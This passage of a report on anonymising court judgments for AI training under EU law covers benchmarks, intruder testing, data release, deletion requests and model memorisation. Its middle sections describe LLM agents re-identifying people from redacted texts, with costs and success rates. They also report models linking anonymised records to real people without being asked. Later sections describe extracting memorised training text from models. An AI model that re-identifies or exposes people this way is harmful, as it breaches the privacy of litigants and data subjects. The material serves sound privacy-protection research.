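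*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark as one of five collections for testing a method that writes its own instructions. A language model starts with one general sentence telling it to anonymise a text, then repeatedly revises that instruction according to scores for privacy and usefulness. The method balanced the two better than earlier methods on all five collections. It also works with openly available models on the user's own computers, so a law firm could anonymise client files without sending them to an outside provider.

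### Measuring the risk to people instead of counting words

Recall is a flawed measure of privacy because it weights all details equally, even though some reveal much more than others. Hiding someone's exact date of birth, for example, protects them much more than hiding their sex. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often an attacker could still identify the person.

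The test used 100 profiles from American census survey data, with invented names, addresses and similar identifiers added. A language model turned each profile into a text, such as a conversation between a doctor and a patient. In one version it stated the details plainly, in another it wrote them in unusual ways, and in a third it only implied the indirect identifiers. After each tool had edited the texts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details.

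The researchers counted the attack as a success if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier. If it did not, they estimated the probability of identifying the right person in the US population from the details it had recovered. They counted a probability above 0.2 as a success, which corresponds to fewer than five people sharing those details.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Written unusually | Only implied |
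|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general privacy instruction | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated editing, with a full list of what to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated editing, with a partial list | 44% | 64% | 22% |

In the last two rows, one copy of GPT-4.1 attacked the text and another revised it, over several rounds. The method worked very well when the researchers listed every kind of detail the attacker would look for. When they listed only five of the 15 kinds, it did worse than a single pass with the general instruction. This is a problem for legal text, because nobody can list every fact that might identify a litigant.

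Language also made a large difference with Presidio. On a smaller set of plainly written texts, the attack succeeded against it 48% of the time in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. GPT-4.1 edited all three languages about equally well. A laboratory with French, Dutch and German judgments should test each language separately.

The percentages are not estimates for real litigants, because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details made them easy to identify, and none of the texts was a legal document. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which are probably better at both editing texts and identifying people from them. The comparison between tools is therefore more useful than the percentages themselves. A later section covers attempts to identify people in real court decisions.

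### Learning from what courts hide

Another approach is to copy decisions courts have already made about privacy. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) did this in *Pile of Law*, a 256-gigabyte collection of mostly American legal and government text. They studied how courts and agencies protect people in their own records and looked for rules that AI developers could apply to training data.

Some of these rules, such as the federal ones on account numbers, are simple enough to apply with a search pattern. Other choices depend on context, such as whether an asylum seeker may appear under a pseudonym. For these, the researchers took decisions from American immigration courts, masked the names in each paragraph, and trained a model to predict from the remaining text whether the decision had used a pseudonym. A developer could run such a model on other documents and hide names wherever a court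 would probably have hidden them.

The method's standard comes from judges who weighed privacy against openness, rather than from an engineer's guess, which makes it attractive. But the model learns that balance from a legal system that names most litigants, so it might leave Marant's name in place. The method therefore suits the Californian company's American judgments, where the CCPA requires no removal, much better than the laboratory's European ones. It could still help the laboratory decide which documents a person should check first.

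### What 99% recall leaves behind

A tool that finds 99% of identifying mentions can still miss at least one in many judgments. Suppose that each judgment contains n = 20 such mentions and that the tool finds each one independently with probability r = 0.99. The probability that it finds all the mentions in a judgment is rⁿ = 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. About 18,200 of the 100,000 judgments would therefore keep at least one identifying mention.

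To catch every mention in 99% of the judgments, the tool would need a recall of 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95%, which means missing no more than about one mention in 2,000.

Twenty mentions may be too few. The students working for Pilán and colleagues masked at least 48 per judgment on average, even though they protected only one person and skipped the legal reasoning. The following table shows how many of the 100,000 judgments would keep at least one mention:

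| Recall | 20 mentions per judgment | 48 mentions per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18,200 | 38,300 |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.95% | 1,000 | 2,400 |

The assumption that errors are independent distorts these numbers, because a tool that misses an unusual surname once will often miss it throughout the judgment. With 20 mentions in each of 100,000 judgments, 99% recall means 20,000 missed mentions. These could affect anywhere from 1,000 judgments, each left completely unedited, to 20,000 judgments with one missed mention each. The figure of 18,200 is therefore close to the worst case for the number of judgments affected, but it doesn't show how badly some people could be exposed.

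Errors can also depend on the type of detail. Presidio's failure with case numbers affected every judgment that contained one, which an average would not have revealed. The calculation also counts imperfectly anonymized judgments rather than identifiable people, and not every missed mention identifies someone. A leftover year of birth may be harmless, but a leftover surname usually is not.

The students needed an average of 22 minutes to mark and check each case, so reading 100,000 judgments by hand would take about 36,700 hours, or 22 years for one full-time employee. Checking a random sample of 300 edited judgments would take 110 hours at the same pace. If reviewers find nothing identifying in the sample, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that at least 99% of the collection is free of identifying details, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Sampling also avoids the assumption that errors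 are independent, since the reviewers count whole judgments and not mentions, but it relies on them noticing every identifying detail.

Even with that result, up to 1,000 judgments could still contain identifying details. Under the EDPB's draft, the laboratory could call the dataset anonymous only if it showed that the remaining details were too weak to identify anyone. For most large collections of judgments, it is more realistic to treat the edited text as pseudonymised personal data. The editing still reduces the harm from a leak and strengthens the case for legitimate interest or research.

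### What masking costs

Masking more identifying details usually means masking more harmless text as well. Pilán and colleagues trained their model with adjustable penalties for missing an identifier and for masking a word unnecessarily. With equal penalties, the model masked 84.7% of quasi-identifiers in a set of trial cases, at a precision of 92.5%. With a penalty ten times larger for misses, it masked 93.6%, but precision fell to 79.5%, meaning that about one masked word in five was unnecessary, compared with about one in 13 before.

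Krčo and colleagues found a similar drawback with Azure. It reduced the risk more than any other tool they ran with ordinary settings, but partly because it removed a lot of text that identified nobody. GPT-4.1 with the general instruction left somewhat more risk but kept much more of the original wording.

Removing names does little harm to performance on many tasks. Deußer and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the identities in Swedish medical records before training a language model on them. The model performed as well as, or nearly as well as, one trained on the original records. This suggests that replacing identities consistently would also work for a tool that summarises judgments, although medical tasks depend less on who did what to whom.

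Dates are a more serious problem for legal work. The law students masked about 90% of the dates, times and durations they had marked, and a model trained without them cannot learn whether a claim was late or a notice period too short. One solution is to shift all the dates in a judgment by the same number of days. Marant's sick leave would still last eleven weeks, but her dismissal would no longer match a date in a newspaper or a colleague's memory. Shifting fails if it moves the dismissal past the day the law changed, because the judgment would then appear to apply the wrong rule.

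Sometimes a fact that identifies a person also decides the case. If a tenant claims that a landlord rejected her because of her Turkish surname, replacing it with "Smith" makes the ruling incomprehensible. The editor can substitute another Turkish surname, but must still leave her ethnic origin visible. In a custody file, the family's neighbours would recognise almost every fact that matters to the judge. Editors can protect the family only by removing the facts that make the file worth studying, which is one reason some researchers use synthetic documents instead.

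## Testing whether people can still be identified

A reader might still work out that the claimant is Ilse Marant even after software with high recall has edited the judgment. The most direct way to check is to ask someone to try to identify the claimant.

### The motivated intruder test

In a motivated intruder test, a person or team acts as an intruder who tries to identify the people in a dataset. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends the test as a starting point in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*. The intruder is reasonably competent, but has no specialist knowledge and commits no crimes. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) summarises the ICO's rules as allowing the intruder to use the internet, libraries and public documents, and to question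 people who could know more. If the data are valuable, the test should assume an intruder with better skills and tools. A controller can run the test itself, but outsiders may think of sources it has overlooked.

The intruder can start from the edited judgment and try to identify the claimant, or start from a person and look for their case. In the second kind of search, the intruder might know that a colleague called Marant lost her job in spring 2023 and look for her case in the collection. Editing a judgment can prevent one kind of search from identifying the claimant without preventing the other.

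An intruder may name the wrong person, so someone who knows the right answer has to check each claim. When staff of the UK's Office for National Statistics tested the 2021 census outputs, they claimed 81 times to have identified someone, and only 40 of those claims were correct. In 59 of the 81, the intruder had looked for family or friends.

To turn the result into a decision, d'Entremont and colleagues multiply two probabilities:

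R = P(A) × P(D | A)

P(A) is the probability that someone attacks the data, and P(D | A) is the probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose an intruder can identify the claimant in 1% of judgments, and access controls reduce the chance of an attack to 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2% risk of identification. On an open website, nobody can control who attacks the data, so it is safer to set P(A) at 1 and rely only on editing the judgments. The ICO requires the controller to record and justify its conclusion, and to review it as technology changes.

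### What researchers believed in 2023

*Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on court decisions, carried out with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The researchers first gave language models Wikipedia biographies without the person's name. With five guesses per page, OpenAI's GPT-4 got at least part of the name right 71% of the time.

People in the court's own rulings were much harder to identify. Across 7,673 rulings from 2019, the models identified one person, and only two small models trained on legal text did so. GPT-4 received only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it replied that the person was not in the text. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was "minimal in the vast majority of cases" and hoped that this would encourage courts to publish more. Deußer and colleagues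 still cited the finding in August 2025.

A smaller experiment in the same study suggested that people can still be identified. The researchers had matched seven rulings to newspaper reports by hand, using clues such as the case number or the length of the sentence imposed. They then gave GPT-4 a program that retrieved passages from about 1,700 articles. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, though it gave only one full name. Without the articles, no model identified any of them. The main experiment had therefore mostly tested what the models retained from training and showed little about what they could find by searching.

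In *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) asked 54 law students to undo the anonymisation of 50 German decisions. The students worked alone for a limited time, were paid the minimum wage, and used only free online sources. Every masking technique in the decisions proved vulnerable, especially the use of initials. But the students were trying to recover any hidden text, including the names of towns and authorities, so a success did not always identify a person.

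### Agents that search the web

By 2026, researchers could test agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search and choose each step based on the last result. Much of this research uses 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in December 2025 after removing some identifying details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned a publication. An agent gave its highest confidence rating to seven matches between an interview and a particular work. Li checked them by hand and rejected one, leaving six. Some of the six works were theses, which have only one author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts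 and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used an agent to try to identify 33 of the same scientists. By their own manual check, it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no name for the other 22. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, tested all 1,250 interviews and found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. The 3.4% figure is more useful to anyone planning to release a whole dataset, because the other two studies selected scientists who discussed their research. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so all three counts are uncertain.

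To check the agent's answers reliably, Lermen and colleagues tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, account names and personal links. The agent still identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had not tried to hide their identities, and the researchers acknowledge that most anonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They also could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

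*AGENTDOXX* tests identification with and without web search. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models that anyone can download and run still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. Switching off search therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

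False matches were common. Six of the strongest set-ups could propose several names per interview, and only 18% to 45% of the names they proposed were correct. When the researchers kept only the names the models had marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker could use the same filter without knowing any of the correct names.

They also tested defences on 143 interviews, each of which at least one set-up had already solved. The table gives the average success rate across 12 set-ups.

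| Defence | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and similar details | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks them, and a model paraphrases the rest | 45.9% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks finds and deletes risky passages | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34.2% |
| An instruction tells the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The false details worked better, but some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. In a judgment, such changes could also misstate the law. The privacy instruction produced the lowest identification rate, but it is the least useful to the laboratory because an attacker who runs a model privately can leave it out. In 37% of the cases where the models obeyed and withheld the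 name, they had already found it.

### Identification as a side effect

A model may identify someone even when the user isn't trying to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test called InferLink. Each model receives two small tables, one anonymised, with exactly one person in both. The researchers used 60 pairs of tables, each with three kinds of request, for a total of 180 tests, and the models had no web access. The table shows how often each model linked the two records, before and after the researchers added a privacy instruction.

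| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a particular person | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

The top row matters most for legal software. A lawyer might ask an agent to compare a judgment with press reports to see how journalists covered the case, and the agent might name the claimant without being asked. The instruction largely prevented this but sometimes made the models less useful. When the request named a particular person, Claude 4.5's score for completing the task fell from 99% to 45%, while GPT-5's fell only from 87% to 82%.

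Each table had only ten rows, so linking records in InferLink is far easier than finding someone in a country's population. The success rate also doesn't penalize wrong links, because a model passed if it made the correct one at any point in the conversation. In separate trials with web search, Ko and colleagues confirmed ten identities from 40 old search histories, which they had chosen because the contents were revealing, and one identity from 30 chatbot conversations.

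### A test on 98,501 people

The largest intruder test so far used Google search data. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competitors, and in July 2026 the European Commission specified how to anonymise the data. Alphabet paid d'Entremont and colleagues to test this anonymisation and checked their matches, but had no part in designing the study.

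From 19 October to 9 November 2026, six people compiled a list of 98,501 named people in six countries, mostly from public sources such as conference programmes, and used language models to look for each person's searches. They submitted 1,972 suspected matches to Alphabet, which confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could not settle the other 761, often because the user had not been signed in. The confirmed matches were 0.094% of the people targeted. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work, worth €105, which the researchers consider too little to deter an attacker.

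The paper had set 0.47% as the highest acceptable rate for one team, and its figures imply roughly this calculation. A limit of 5%, taken from existing guidance, rises to 11.9% because contracts and audits make an attack less likely. It then falls to about 2.4% after allowing for errors in the data and in checking matches. If five teams attack independently, the limit t for each follows from 1 − (1 − t)⁵ = 0.024, which gives about 0.48%.

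The result was well below the limit, but this depends on the unsettled matches. If all 761 were correct, the rate would be 0.87%, nearly twice the limit. The 0.47% threshold also doesn't transfer easily to court judgments. In the laboratory's collection, it would allow 470 identifiable judgments. The calculation also relies on controls that would not exist if the laboratory published the dataset openly.

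Most of the paper's legal criticism concerns the Commission, whose measures protect the people who type searches but not the people they search for. The paper also finds the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation ambiguous. One test in the draft is whether an isolated record allows someone to single out a person. This could mean that a record unique in the whole population is enough, or that an outsider must also have realistic access to information connecting the record to the person. The researchers prefer the second reading. They add that the draft leaves unclear how this test relates to the separate test for inferences, and whether a controller always needs a numerical limit on risk.

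The choice of reading could decide whether a judgment counts as anonymous. If uniqueness were enough to make a judgment identifiable, hardly any could be anonymous and an intruder test would be pointless. The researchers' reading seems better, because otherwise there would be little reason to examine isolated records further. But they judge the risk by an average, which conflicts with the draft because the EDPB wants the risk to be insignificant for every person. A low average did not protect the 93 people whose searches the researchers found.

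### What this means for judgments

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Swiss test using agents that can search the web. The 2023 result is therefore out of date, but there is no newer figure for court decisions. A repeat would need a court's help, since often only the court can confirm whether a name is correct.

The interview results probably overstate the danger to an ordinary litigant. Scientists publish papers, and the people behind *AGENTDOXX* had publicised themselves online. Someone in a dispute over unpaid rent may have left no public trace of it. As a rough model, the share of judgments that an agent can solve is

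p = a × b × c

where a is the share of cases that public web pages connect to a name, b is the chance that the agent finds those pages, and c is the chance that it then names the right person. In *AGENTDOXX*, a was effectively 1, since everyone had a web page. The best b was 53% and the average c was 91%, which gives 48%, the same as the best overall result. If a were only 2% for judgments, p would be about 1%, or roughly 1,000 of the laboratory's 100,000.

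Nobody has measured a for judgments. Nyffenegger and colleagues needed intensive manual work to find even seven Swiss rulings that the press had made identifiable, which suggests a is small. It must be much higher for murders, celebrity divorces and disputes in small towns. Deuber and colleagues point out that judgments often describe rare events of the kind that reach the news. Official databases can also supply the connection. Earlier Swiss researchers identified companies by matching project numbers in rulings with public procurement records.

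An agent can identify a litigant by combining details from several pages. A local newspaper might report that an unnamed hospital pharmacist had sued over a dismissal, and an old staff page might list Marant as the pharmacist. In the Swiss examples, too, it took several articles together to reveal the person. Litigants used to be protected because this kind of searching was tedious, but agents now do it for a few dollars.

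These experiments also hardly test the risk that acquaintances will identify someone. Marant's former colleagues already know about her illness and dismissal, and they have more reason than a stranger to look for the judgment. The ethics board for the Google test did not let the team target people they knew. Such limits are one reason to be cautious about a low measured risk. In *Deanonymisation risk of unstructured text*, from a German project on anonymising court decisions, Evert (2025) considers controlled experiments on combinations of quasi-identifiers "almost impossible".

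### A test for the 100,000 judgments

The laboratory can still run a useful test if it treats the result as a measure of what one kind of attacker could do. It could draw 3,000 edited judgments at random, in proportion to its sources: 1,500 from France, 600 from the Netherlands, and 300 each from the German federal courts, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights. Separate results for each source would be useful because a method that works on one type of judgment may fail on another. The expert interviewed in heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans* would likewise allow fully automatic anonymisation only for court levels, fields of law and types of text in which it has proved reliable.

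The test could run as follows:

1. The laboratory mixes in 50 control judgments whose parties a researcher has already managed to identify from public sources.
2. Two agents from different developers try to identify the people in each judgment, including witnesses and children. At $1 to $4 per attempt, the 6,100 attempts would cost between $6,100 and $24,400.
3. Lawyers who read the local language investigate the most promising leads, using newspaper archives and public registers.
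4. For 300 of the judgments, a researcher writes down what a colleague or neighbour might know, such as the workplace and the month of the dismissal. Another team uses these notes to search the edited collection for the case.
5. The courts check the proposed names and return only totals, along with the type of detail that gave each person away.

An ethics board should approve the plan first. No one should contact the people concerned or circulate unconfirmed names, since a wrong match could identify another pharmacist as the one with Marant's depression. The Californian company could run the same test on deidentified files, since the CCPA allows this.

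Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights need a different test because the court publishes most applicants' names. The laboratory can check the agents' matches itself, but it has to block the original judgments from the search results, much as Wen and Li blocked the Reddit pages behind their interviews. The test then measures only how well the judgments were edited. Even if the agents failed, the applicants would remain identifiable because the original judgments are public.

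The sample size depends on how small a risk the laboratory wants to rule out, as with the 300 edited judgments in the previous section. To rule out with 95% confidence that people can be identified in a share p or more of the judgments, the laboratory needs to test n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) judgments and identify no one.

| Highest share to rule out | Sample needed if the test identifies nobody | Sample needed if it identifies people in one judgment | Judgments that could still be identifiable |
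|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 | 1,000 |
| 0.47% | 636 | about 1,010 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 100 |

If no one could be identified in any of the 3,000, the upper limit would therefore be 0.1% for the whole collection. The limits for individual sources would be higher, at about 0.2% for the French judgments, 0.5% for the Dutch and 1% for each of the others.

These limits assume that the intruders find every person who can be found, and the 50 controls show what share they miss. If the intruders identified people in 40 of the controls, the laboratory should divide the limit by 0.8, which raises it from 0.1% to 0.125%. The corrected limit may still be too low, because somebody has already solved the control cases and they may be easier than the others.

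The laboratory should write down its decision rule before the test starts. As a precaution, it could count every unsettled match as a successful identification. If the intruders identify anyone, the laboratory should correct the cause throughout the collection and draw a new sample, since deleting only that judgment would leave similar ones in place. If they identify nobody, up to 100 judgments could still be identifiable. That remaining risk is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's draft, but the result would support giving approved researchers access under contract.

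The laboratory should repeat the test whenever much better agents appear. The newest model that Wen and Li tested dates from July 2026, and they describe the progress since April 2025 as a qualitative change. If a later test identified people, the laboratory could withdraw the judgments concerned from a restricted-access dataset, but it could not recall copies downloaded from an open website.

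## Releasing the dataset and answering deletion requests

The laboratory must weigh the remaining risk that people in the edited judgments could be identified against the value of letting others check its work. Other researchers need the judgments to repeat its experiments, and publishing them online would give any researcher access.

### Four ways to release a dataset

The laboratory needs a legal basis under the GDPR for releasing the dataset as well as for training on it. Releasing health data or criminal convictions also requires an exception or authorisation, as training on them does. The table compares the options for files that still count as personal data.

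| Release | Who is responsible | What happens to copies | What reproducibility is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | The laboratory for publishing; each user the GDPR covers for their own use | They spread, and the laboratory does not know who has them | None at first, but versions diverge after deletions |
| Access on application | The laboratory for choosing recipients; each recipient for its own research | The contract can require recipients to delete them | Only approved researchers can repeat the work |
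| Secure room | The laboratory for the room; visiting researchers too if they decide how to use the data | The files stay on one server | Others need permission and enough computing power on that server |
| No release | The laboratory alone | Only the laboratory's own copies exist | Others can read the code and scores but cannot check the data |

The laboratory is not usually responsible for what an independent recipient does later, but it must justify its decision to hand over the files.

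After *EDPS v SRB*, edited files can be anonymous for some recipients, but a cloud company that runs the laboratory's secure room could not normally rely on that, because it would be a processor. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation judge a processor's data from the controller's perspective.

The laboratory can offer contracts from EDGAR, the American filings database, for open download once it has replaced the signatories' names. For the judgments, it is safer to make researchers apply for access, on terms that could follow those of the Cambridge Law Corpus. Client files should be kept in a secure room, if they leave the law firm at all. Visiting researchers would write their program using invented files and send it to the server to run on the real ones, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Any model trained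 on the client files should also stay in the room.

For court judgments, the laboratory could also publish its editing software and a list of case numbers, so that others could download the texts from the courts and rebuild the dataset. They might not get exactly the same texts, because courts correct and withdraw judgments. The case numbers may also be personal data.

### Sending data outside the EU

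The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The laboratory can send data without a special transfer agreement to a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as the UK or Japan. In the United States, the Commission's finding covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and most universities cannot join. The laboratory would normally sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses with an American university and assess whether American law undermines them.

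If a researcher at that university views the files remotely, this counts as a transfer under the GDPR even though no file leaves the server. The rule for open websites is less clear. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer had not transferred data abroad merely by putting it on a web page. That case concerned an individual's page under the directive that preceded the GDPR, so it only weakly supports the view that publishing a dataset on an open website is not a transfer.

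### One deletion request

Suppose Ilse Marant reads the laboratory's public notice and asks the laboratory to delete case 217/24. By then it has shared the edited judgments with 12 research groups and trained a model on them.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives Marant a right to erasure only in certain cases, for example if the laboratory no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to continue after Marant objects. Marant objects because of the health details. The laboratory agrees to delete the judgment because the research exception applies only if erasure would seriously impair the research, which it cannot plausibly claim for one judgment in 100,000. It has a month to act, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex.

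The laboratory finds the judgment by its case number and deletes the source file it originally downloaded. It cannot delete the court's own copy, so Marant must ask the court separately.

**Derived copies.** A judgment that the laboratory must delete may also exist in an edited version, a file of tokens ready for training, a search index, a set of expert labels and several backups. An appeal judgment may repeat the same facts under a different case number. The laboratory can find all of these quickly only if it gave each dispute a code at the start and kept that code in every later file. If it restores a backup that still contains the judgment, it must delete the judgment again.

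Changing a few more details would not be enough if readers could still recognise Marant as the only pharmacist at Torvik hospital. In a report based on answers from 764 controllers, the EDPB (2026) criticised some of them for using ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting the data.

**Third parties' copies.** Article 19 requires the laboratory to tell every recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The laboratory can easily write to 12 research groups, and their contracts can require them to delete the judgment within, for example, a week. If the laboratory had published the dataset openly, Article 17(2) would require it to take reasonable steps to inform others who were using the data. It could put a notice on the download page, but many users would never see it. If the notice said that version 1.1 omits case 217/24, it would also show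 everyone with version 1.0 which judgment someone wanted to hide.

Deletion can also affect research results. If five claimants have their cases removed from a test set of 500, a model's score could change by about one percentage point even if the model stays the same. The laboratory should therefore number each version of the test set and report which one it used.

Deleting the files does not change the trained model's parameters. Marant's request covers the model only if the model contains personal data about Marant, and European authorities have disagreed about whether models contain such data.

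### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models never store personal data. In its example, a model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and stores only numbers that make "ller" more likely than other tokens to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The Commissioner contrasts these fragments with the IP addresses and exam answers that the Court of Justice has classed as personal data, each of which refers to a particular person.

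The Commissioner accepts that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but replies that output can match training text by coincidence. It adds that an attacker needs expertise and access to the training data, and may have to break the law. Under the Court's case law, only lawful means that do not take disproportionate effort count. Marant could therefore ask to have what a chatbot says about her corrected or deleted, but could not request anything about the model itself. The Danish authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

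Five months after the Hamburg paper, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Information can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and it can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, is never anonymous. Other models are anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

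- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether or not they are trying to

The EDPB considers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from a model, including people who obtain the model without permission. An authority may therefore expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. The developer must document its tests, and passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the documents do not convince the authority, it can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the authority has not extracted any data itself.

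The EDPB has not changed its approach since then. According to Freshfields, the inference test in the EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation covers generative models that leak individual training data when queried. The law firm VISCHER takes a position between Hamburg's and the view that every model contains personal data. Its *Language models with and without personal data* treats the prompt as the means of identification, and whether a model contains personal data then depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that draws out such data in the particular application.

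Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak, because an ordinary text file also consists of numbers that mean nothing individually. The relevant test is whether the model can combine tokens into facts about Marant that the user did not supply. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that memorised personal data could make the model itself personal data.

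The Hamburg Commissioner's argument about effort is better, but it works less well for court judgments. The Commissioner mentions an attack whose queries cost only $200, and objects that this figure leaves out the expertise required and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. But an attacker who obtained a passage about Marant could look for it in a public court database, and wouldn't need to break into anything if the developer had published the model.

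Two copyright rulings address a similar question, though neither decides what counts as personal data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that an image model from Stability AI did not store copies of its training pictures.

### What extraction experiments show

The usual test for memorised text prompts a model with 50 tokens and checks whether it reproduces the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Shorter tests can wrongly count a predictable phrase as memorised.

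*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this error by comparing training text with similar text outside the model's training data. The test used Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the others. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction.

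The researchers also tested a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 with a famous quotation from an ice hockey player, but also with a remark a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training. This supports Hamburg's warning that output matching a text does not prove the model stored that text.

Another of their results points the other way, because it shows that a model can memorise text that nobody would ever see it produce. The probability that a model generates a passage y after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

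P(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Llama 3.1 70B gave very low probabilities to unseen 50-token passages from books, so Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its probability exceeded a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. In a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the average token has a probability of about 0.38, but someone generating a million passages a second would take about 32 million years, on average, to produce it. Cooper and colleagues regard such a passage as memorised but not extractable.

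Under the EDPB's test, text that nobody can realistically extract from a model would not by itself stop the model from being anonymous. But anyone who has a passage and can download the model can calculate the probability the model assigns to that passage, without waiting for the model to produce it. An opponent who held one letter from a client file could use this calculation to find evidence that the developer had trained on the file.

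The laboratory could apply the same comparison to its own model. Suppose it keeps 999 similar judgments out of the training data and scores a passage from each. If it accepts a 1% chance of wrongly calling an unseen judgment memorised, Marant's judgment must score higher than the tenth-highest of the 999 to count as memorised. A lower score would not show that the model had forgotten the judgment, because a different prompt might produce a higher score. The test can therefore help Marant prove that the model memorised the judgment, but the laboratory cannot use it to prove anonymity as the EDPB expects.

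How much a model memorises also depends on its training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts into the training data of language models up to 256 times each, including judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from the benchmark by Pilán and colleagues. The models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the training data, and could forget text that appeared only early in training. They therefore recommend using a larger training set and placing sensitive text near the beginning of training.

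A developer who fine-tunes a general model on judgments does the opposite by training on a small collection of legal text last. At 5,000 tokens each, 100,000 judgments contain 500 million tokens, or 0.5% of the size of the smaller *Hubble* collection. The *Hubble* experiments covered pretraining, so fine-tuning may behave differently, but the results give the laboratory a reason to remove duplicates and mix in other text.

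### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

Suppose the Californian company trained its model on client files without a valid GDPR ground. The EDPB's opinion distinguishes three scenarios.

A company may unlawfully train a model that contains personal data and then use the model itself. If an authority orders the company to delete the data, the company normally can't keep using it in the model. Even without an order, the unlawful training weakens the company's claim to a legitimate interest in running the model.

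A law firm that installs another organisation's model containing personal data must make much the same checks as the buyer of a dataset. The EDPB expects a more thorough check if the model poses greater risks to the people in the data. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that this would take considerable effort. Under the Hamburg view, the check would be unnecessary because unlawful training would not affect the firm's use of the model.

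If a company trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, except when users enter new personal data, and the unlawful training does not make the model's later use unlawful. An authority can still punish the company for the training. The company cannot just assert that the model is anonymous, and the EDPB (2025) secretariat warned in a presentation that "the bar is high".

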